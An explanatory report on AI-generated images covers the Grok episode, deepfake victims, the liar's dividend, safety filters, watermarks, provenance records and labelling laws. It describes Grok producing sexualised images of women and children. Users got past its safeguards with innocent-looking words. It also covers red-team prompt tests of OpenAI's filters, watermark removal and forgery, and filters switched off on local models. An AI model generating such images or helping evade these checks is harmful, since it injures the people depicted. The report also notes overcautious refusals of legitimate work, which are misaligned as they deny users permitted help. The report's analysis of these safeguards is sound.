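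Within days, users were asking Grok to remove the clothes from women and children in ordinary photographs. When they asked in a public thread, anyone could see the results. xAI and X told the regulator that they began investigating on 28 December, and that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

Several groups estimated the scale from samples of the published images.

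| Estimate by | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | nine days from late December | at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them of children |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | people in minimal clothing in more than half of the images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | people in minimal clothing in close to 10% of the images |

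The newspaper's figure comes from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how the Center for Countering Digital Hate reached its larger total. AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, or 65%, and the group applied that share to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period:

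0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

Random sampling error is tiny for the estimate of 3 million images but larger for the estimate of 23,000 images of children. The second estimate implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so the true number could easily be 20% higher or lower, even if the software judged every age correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. It also counts sexualised images, some of which may not meet the legal definition. The samples don't separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented people, so nobody knows how many people Grok's users targeted.

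X first warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Newswav reported that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The fall to about 10% in the AI Forensics samples suggests that the company could reduce the problem quickly once it tried. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people afterwards.

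In Canada, X and xAI argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The privacy commissioner rejected this in June because the companies had built Grok, hosted it and made money from it. The commissioner found that they had no valid consent from the people shown and had not proved that their new safeguards worked. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, while xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its own app. According to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, the commissioner had recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place, but the commissioner cannot impose fines.

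European regulators have been slower. The UK regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January and said in October that it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the subject hadn't consented. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not resolved it by early December. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU, and that in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

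### The victims

Before the Grok episode, making such a picture usually required a specialised "nudify" app. Even so, in a survey led by Rebecca Umbach and published in 2024, 2.2% of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries said that somebody had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, or threatened to. That figure excludes victims who never found out.

In February 2026 UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been the subject of sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In the worst-affected countries, one child in 25 had been. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and about 6% said they had been victims of such deepfakes.

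In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, 15% of high school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the 2023–24 school year. The share of students who were victims could be much smaller. For example, if 150 students in a school of 1,000 know of the same picture, 15% of students know of a deepfake but only one may be a victim.

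Generated pictures can cause harm even when the people sharing them know they are fake, as a case in Louisiana shows. In August 2025, generated nude pictures of girls at a middle school spread on Snapchat, where messages disappear. According to the Associated Press, the principal doubted that the pictures existed. A 13-year-old victim then saw a boy showing one on the school bus and hit him, and the school expelled her. The police later charged two boys. Labelling the pictures as generated would only have told the pupils what they already knew.

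### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the advantage a person gains by dismissing a true recording as fake. The lie becomes more plausible as fakes become more common. Among pictures that a politician has denied,

chance that the picture is real = real pictures denied / (real pictures denied + fakes denied)

Suppose newspapers receive 100 embarrassing pictures of politicians, two of them fake. Innocent politicians deny all the fakes, and guilty ones deny half of the real pictures. The politicians therefore deny 49 real pictures and two fakes, so a denied picture is still 96% likely to be real. If 40 of the 100 are fake, they deny 30 real pictures and 40 fakes, and the chance that a denied picture is real falls to 43%. A guilty politician benefits even if nobody has ever made a fake of them. This liar's dividend depends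 on the share of pictures that voters think are fake, so alarming news reports about deepfakes can increase it too.

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at Kamala Harris's rally in Detroit was AI-generated. Thousands of people had attended, and news agencies had their own pictures and video. In September 2025 a video showed somebody throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump's press office told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump then said the video was probably AI-generated. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

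Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, and some then saw a statement in which the politician called the story false. The false denial won back some support when the evidence was a written report, and worked better than an apology or silence. The denial made little difference when participants had watched a video.

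The test didn't include photographs, so it is unclear whether they would protect the truth as well as video did. The experiments also took place between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing generated video. Law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios that he now worries more about people dismissing real material than about fakes fooling them.

Doubt can also spread without anyone lying. In a study of about 2,000 people in Britain, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed some participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. Some of this caution is healthy, since fakes do circulate there, but it also makes it harder for someone with a genuine video of a crime to be believed.

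## Safety filters, watermarks and disclosure rules

If someone who wanted to frame a mayor asked ChatGPT for a photograph of her taking an envelope of cash, OpenAI's safety filters would check the request and probably stop it. If a picture did get through, it would carry hidden marks that a social network could read and use to label it for viewers. Laws in Europe, China and parts of the United States now require some of these steps. But anyone can download a free generator that has no filters and adds no marks.

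### Checks before and after drawing

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points. A language model first reads the prompt and refuses it if it breaks the company's rules. A second model, which reads both text and pictures, then examines everything that goes into the generator, including any photographs the user uploaded. The same model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

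OpenAI also analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together, because inputs that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, a clothing shop might ask to "change the clothes to a swimsuit", but the same prompt is harmful when applied to a portrait of a classmate.

In April OpenAI measured how much each safety check adds, using 3,112 prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures from Images 2.0. The model made 685 such pictures. The image check caught 598 and the prompt check 529. Together they caught 658, because the prompt check stopped 60 that the image check missed. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both, but 27 did. A picture that gets past one check is therefore at most slightly more likely to get past the other.

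In its "thinking" mode, 6.7% of the pictures Images 2.0 produced were forbidden, compared with 22% without it, because the model often turned a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. The filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures made in thinking mode, perhaps because these were subtler. In each mode, just under 1% of all pictures were forbidden and got past every check.

The September test covered both versions of Images 2.5, and Images 2.0 was retested for comparison. The table shows how often a prompt led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen.

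| Type of prompt | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0% | 0% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

None of the differences between the old and new models is statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a test of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. If so, the top row represents 51, 34 and 44 pictures. The percentages for the sexual category are consistent with 193 prompts, so the apparent fall from 2.07% to 0.52% would be from four pictures to one. There were apparently only 39 extremism prompts, and a system that failed on 7% of such prompts could still pass all 39 by luck.

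The failure rate was highest for wrongdoing, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this category includes forged receipts or identity papers. It also doesn't explain why Images 2.0 let through 1.64% in September, up from 0.9% in April. The grading may have become stricter. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to compare failure rates from different tests.

### Why the failure rate doesn't apply to everyday use

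People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's systems, and 1.09% of that is about 44 million. That would be a wildly wrong estimate of how many forbidden pictures get out, because almost nobody who asks for a birthday card is trying to break the rules. The calculation needs another number:

forbidden pictures shown = requests × share that try to break the rules × failure rate

If one request in 10,000 were such an attempt, there would be 400,000 attempts a week, and about 4,400 would succeed. If it were one in 1,000, about 44,000 would succeed. OpenAI hasn't published the actual share, and real attempts may be easier or harder to stop than the test prompts.

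A person can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, half of users would succeed within 64 attempts. In practice, some requests fail every time, and a company can suspend an account that keeps making them. But users can learn from each refusal. The test can't measure that effect because it uses a fixed list of prompts.

Filters also refuse legitimate work, including some of the briefs that Chen and colleagues based on prize-winning designs. An illustrator who asks for a diagram for a breast cancer leaflet may also be refused. OpenAI's system card gives no rate for wrongful refusals, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work the filters block to keep their failure rate low.

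### Other companies' filters

There seems to be no common test of different companies' filters. In late 2025 NewsGuard asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for pictures supporting 30 false claims and got all 30. OpenAI's figure for political prompts is 1% or less, but the two results are not directly comparable. OpenAI counts breaches of its own rules, while NewsGuard counted pictures it considered misleading, some of which a company's rules may allow.

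Companies also let some customers adjust the filters. Google's developer service for its Imagen models offered several levels of strictness and an option to exclude people from pictures. Adjustable filters make sense for a hospital or a horror film studio, but they mean that test results from the consumer app may not apply to another company's app built on the same generator.

Product design can matter as much as filtering, as the Grok episode showed when xAI put an edit button on other people's photographs. Meta was much faster to withdraw a feature that was similarly easy to misuse. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Image generator let users tag public accounts and use their posts to make pictures. Users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and Meta dropped the feature after three days.

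### Generators without a company in between

A filter on a company's servers only works if the user has to go through those servers. People can run open-weight generators such as FLUX 3 Image Klein on their own computers, where nobody else sees the prompt or the picture.

In 2022, Stable Diffusion came with a filter that compared each finished picture with a short list of sexual concepts and blacked out close matches. Researchers led by Javier Rando found that it ignored violence, and because it ran on the user's own machine, the user could switch it off.

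Developers can build some protection into the model. In 2025, Black Forest Labs removed sexual pictures from the training data for one of its open-weight models and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to exclude known images of child abuse. A generator trained without such pictures is worse at making them. But users can train an open-weight model further on pictures they choose.

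Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to generate pictures of particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many of the models were meant for making sexual pictures without consent.

The filters at large companies are still worthwhile because finding, installing and adapting an open-weight model takes some effort, and most of the people who misused Grok probably wouldn't have bothered. Filters are more likely to stop a schoolboy acting on impulse than a criminal who sells forged passports, because the criminal can spend a weekend setting up software and then use it for years.

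### How a file gets a signed history

OpenAI and Google attach a provenance record to the pictures their systems make. They use a format from C2PA, an industry coalition. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a program builds one:

1. It writes statements about the picture, such as when it made it and with which software.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash.
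3. It combines the statements and the hash into a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, without knowing the secret key. If someone later edits the picture or the statements, the check fails.

The source-type field in the record shows whether a picture came entirely from a generator, is a photograph that AI has altered or enhanced, or is a composite with at least one generated part. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a loaf for Field & Flour, and a generator replaces the kitchen behind it with a wheat field. The new record lists the original photograph as its parent and the change as an AI edit. It can also mark the region that changed, so a reader could learn that only the wheat field was generated.

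The program may also store the prompt and the reference pictures. That could help a designer who has to show how much of a picture is their own work, but a client may not want its prompts in a public file.

A valid signature proves who signed the claim about how an image was made and that nobody has changed the file since, but the claim itself can still be false. A camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated picture, and editing software can sign a record that leaves out the AI step. A newspaper therefore has to decide which signers to trust, much as it does with human sources.

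### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's watermark, which uses two neural networks. The encoder changes many pixels of a finished picture very slightly, in a pattern that depends on the picture. The decoder scores how likely any given picture is to contain the watermark.

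The developers train the two networks together. They mark some pictures and leave others unmarked, apply random edits such as cropping, compression and colour filters to both, and adjust the networks to reduce

missed marks + false alarms, subject to: difference between original and marked picture ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. A larger ε would make the mark more robust but easier to see, and storing more information in the mark would make it more fragile. Flat logos and black-and-white drawings are the hardest pictures to mark because they have little texture to hide it. To check a new version, the team tried to pick the marked copy from a side-by-side pair, aiming for accuracy close to chance.

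The version of the SynthID watermark that Google offers to partners stores 136 bits of information, which can identify the company that made the picture. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can work with any generator, including a competitor's. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest edits. The table compares the partner version with WAM, a research watermark from Meta that had the next-best overall results.

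| Edits after marking | SynthID marks found | WAM marks found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google DeepMind tested its own watermark, SynthID, but SynthID outperformed the others by a wide margin. Human raters also found that it caused the least visible damage to images, so a stronger mark alone doesn't explain its lead.

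A false-alarm rate of 0.1% still matters on a social network. If 10,000 of a million pictures carry the mark, the decoder finds nearly all of them but also flags about 990 unmarked ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the decoder would miss more marks.

The test also doesn't cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. They expect removal to be particularly easy when the watermarking networks are public. Users who run an open-weight generator at home can leave out the step that adds the mark.

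### What a mark proves

A SynthID mark is strong evidence that a system from Google or one of its partners made or edited a picture, but it doesn't show that the picture is misleading. If a journalist asks Gemini to brighten a genuine photograph of a flood, the result may carry the same mark as a generated picture of a flood. The C2PA record could show which picture was edited and which was generated, if the file still has it.

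Someone could also forge a watermark. Adding one to a real photograph of a mayor taking a bribe, for example, would give the mayor an excuse to call the photograph fake. SynthID makes forgery harder by tying each pattern to the picture it marks. Gowal and colleagues also suggest comparing a suspicious picture with stored fingerprints of the generator's output, since a picture with a forged watermark would have no match.

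A missing mark does not show whether a picture was AI-generated. The picture may come from a camera or from a generator that adds no marks, or it may have lost its marks. The verification tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore returns no conclusion when it finds neither a record nor a watermark.

People often remove identifying marks from generated pictures by accident. Uploading a picture, taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the C2PA record. Watermarks survive most of these changes but may fail after heavy cropping, compression or editing. In July Reuters tested Meta's new detector on 40 pictures from Muse Image, according to GDN Online. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied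 that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union news verification site, found that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a generated picture.

### What social networks show

Most people never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on the social network to read the marks and display a label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (2026), a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five networks that had promised to label such content.

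| Network | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

According to Indicator, the networks together labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%) in the previous audit, in October 2025. Every network except Instagram had improved by March.

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because their software could read only some of the formats that generators use for the AI label. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for news pictures, reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised the posts from OpenAI and Meta but not those from Google. Meta wrote the label into ordinary photo metadata, while the other two companies put it inside a C2PA record,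 and Google used a more complex version than OpenAI did. IPTC recommends that generators write the label in both places, which would take them little effort.

These are also easy cases, because the test pictures came from companies that had agreed to mark them and nobody had tried to hide that they were generated. The share of all generated pictures that get a label is presumably lower.

Labels can also end up on the wrong pictures. In 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs whose owners had made small edits with AI tools in Photoshop. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less insulting to photographers, but it is also less informative because it covers both photographs with a speck of dust removed and images of people who don't exist.

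### How labels affect belief

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many participants assumed that AI had written the whole story without human supervision.

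An AI label therefore reduces belief in true content as well as false content, which is bad for a charity whose generated illustration sits beside an accurate report. Different wording may help. When Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people in five countries what various labels meant, people associated "AI-generated" with how the content was made and words such as "manipulated" with an attempt to mislead. A network could use the first for a harmless picture and the second for the mayor's envelope, but a program that reads metadata can't distinguish the two, so somebody would have to check the facts. Even an accurate warning has a limited effect, as Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with deepfake confessions showed.

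Labels on some pictures could also make the others seem more trustworthy. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand found this effect with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. People who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people were willing to share only 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without one. They apparently took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody had checked the story. The effect disappeared when true headlines carried their own mark.

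AI labels on pictures may not have exactly the same effect, since those experiments tested warnings about whether text was true. But the mistake is easy to make. The table shows how much a reader should learn from a missing label if 200 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are generated.

| Share of generated pictures labelled | Generated pictures left unlabelled | Chance that an unlabelled picture is generated |
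|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| 14%, as on Instagram | 172 of 972 | 18% |
| 67%, as on LinkedIn | 66 of 866 | 8% |

Instagram labels so few AI-generated images that a missing label is very weak evidence that a picture is real. Readers who are reassured by a missing label would be better off with no labels at all.

### How labels affect advertising

Advertisers have a financial reason to avoid labelling AI images. Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose found that advertisements made wholly by an image generator performed better than those by human experts, but that disclosing AI use made the generated advertisements roughly 30% less effective. The loss seems to come from viewers' opinion of AI, since the label did not change the quality of the pictures.

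If a shop sells $1,000 worth of shampoo through an unlabelled AI-generated advertisement but $700 worth through a labelled one, labelling loses it $300 in sales. A competitor that doesn't label its advertisements avoids this loss. A legal duty to label would remove the competitor's advantage if regulators enforced it, because every advertiser would face the same loss.

Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University tested the AI disclaimers that some states require on political advertisements and found that they lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the advertisement. This may help explain why most of the AI-made campaign videos in the 2026 midterms had no disclaimer.

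### The rules in force in late 2026

| Rule | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older generators) | Providers mark generated images; professional users disclose deepfakes |
| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | 2 December 2026 | No AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent, or for child abuse material |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata |
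| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2026 for platforms | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Hidden marks and a free public detector |
| California's law on property pictures | 1 January 2026 | Estate agents disclose altered pictures and supply the originals |

### Europe

The AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated images, but most of these images need no visible label. EBU Spotlight's description of the Act as requiring a label on all AI-generated or modified content is therefore too broad. Professional users must tell viewers about deepfakes, which under the Act include realistic false pictures of existing objects and places as well as people. A hotel that advertises with a generated picture of its own pool would have to disclose that the picture is generated if guests would mistake it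 for a photograph. For obvious satire and art, a less intrusive disclosure is enough.

Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Generators already on sale before August had four more months to add marks. Pictures already in circulation by then don't need marks, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by Cobalt, another law firm.

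The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its disclosure rule. A campaign that publishes a fake picture of the mayor has to disclose that it was made with AI, but a resident who posts the same picture from a private account doesn't. The image generator's provider still has to mark the resident's picture as AI-generated, which helps only if the provider follows the law and the mark survives. The disclosure rule in Article 50 therefore mainly affects companies and campaigns that would prefer not to mention their use of AI.

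The new bans deal with harm that disclosure can't prevent. They cover realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The ban in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to a provider if its system is meant to produce such pictures, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce them without significant technical changes.

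The first situation describes a "nudify" app, and the second seems to describe Grok at the start of 2026. Open-weight generators are harder to classify. A model that can make sexual pictures of real people as soon as someone downloads it probably falls under the ban, but one that needs further training by the user first may not, depending on what courts consider a significant change. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

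The AI Act's exemption for personal use probably covers a schoolboy who generates a fake nude image of a classmate, which leaves his case to national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize sharing such images when doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems that companies such as OpenAI build on their own general models, and AI features inside the largest platforms. National authorities supervise most of the businesses that use those systems. As of early December, regulators don't appear to have announced any fine under Article 50 or the new bans.

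### China

China's rules go further than Europe's because they require a label that viewers can see. The height of the label's letters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side, so a square picture 1,000 pixels wide needs letters at least 50 pixels high. The file must also contain a hidden record of its origin.

Platforms have to look for that record and show one of three notices. A picture with a record is labeled as AI-generated. If the record is missing but the uploader says that AI made the picture, it is labeled as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only finds signs of AI, the picture is labeled as suspected AI-generated. Three notices are more informative than a single label because readers can see how strong the evidence is.

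Users can ask a provider for a picture without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months. Designers can therefore still get clean pictures for clients, and the authorities can trace someone who misuses one. This record-keeping also reduces privacy for everyone, including people whose satire the government dislikes.

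The regulator began a national campaign against misuse of AI in April 2025. It reported acting against 3,500 AI products and removing 960,000 items in the first phase. Those totals don't measure compliance with the new rules, because they include many things besides missing labels and date from before the rules took effect.

### Removal in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main federal law on sexual deepfakes, made it a crime in May 2025 to publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including generated ones that look authentic. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such a picture and known identical copies within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images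 Online* (2026) describes the range of platforms covered as broad.

The FTC first sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). It told the sites that they appeared to lack a way to request removal, but the letters were not formal findings that the sites had broken the law.

The removal duty doesn't depend on how somebody made the picture, so it covers pictures from open-weight generators too. But removal can come too late, because a victim has to find the picture first, and in 48 hours a whole school can see it. For the girls in Louisiana, whose pictures spread in disappearing messages, there might have been nothing left to remove. An altered copy may also need a new request.

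Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will remove lawful pictures. A platform risks a $53,088 penalty for keeping a picture and none for deleting it, so it has a reason to delete before checking whether a request is valid. The law doesn't punish people who make false requests, so a politician could be tempted to use it to remove an embarrassing but lawful photograph.

### State rules on marks, elections and property

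The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply to fake pictures of politicians unless the pictures are intimate. More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, most of which require a disclaimer or ban deceptive material shortly before a vote. Texas passed one of the first in 2019, but it covers only videos, not generated photographs.

These laws can conflict with free speech protections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws. One banned deceptive election deepfakes, which violated the constitutional protection of speech. The other required large platforms to block them, which conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Rules that only require a campaign to disclose its own use of AI are easier to defend, but they cover official advertisements and not fakes that an anonymous account posts the night before an election.

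California's AI Transparency Act requires image-generator providers with more than a million monthly users to mark their pictures and offer a free detector. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of 13 large providers didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector in August 2026. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every image from its own company's system. Large platforms must start showing provenance information in January 2027, which should make the metadata more useful.

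New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" since June 2026. The small print in the Guess advertisement in *Vogue* would probably satisfy that law if readers could easily notice it. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which a fashion brand could treat as a campaign expense.

California's law on property pictures is narrower but unusually well designed. An estate agent who adds furniture, hides damp or removes a pylon from the view has to say so and give buyers the original picture. Buyers can compare the two versions, which is far more useful than just knowing that somebody used AI. Ordinary adjustments to brightness or cropping are exempt if they don't change how the property looks. But the law applies only to licensed agents and people working for them. Criminals who advertise flats that don't exist would ignore it, and they have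 no original picture to provide.

Labelling laws are unlikely to stop such fraud. Claiming money with a fake receipt or a generated image of a dent was already illegal, and someone willing to commit fraud won't label the image as generated. Mandatory hidden watermarks could still help an insurer catch a claimant who uses a popular generator without thinking about them. The insurer would have to ask for the original file and run it through several companies' detectors, because most detectors recognise only images from their own company's generator.
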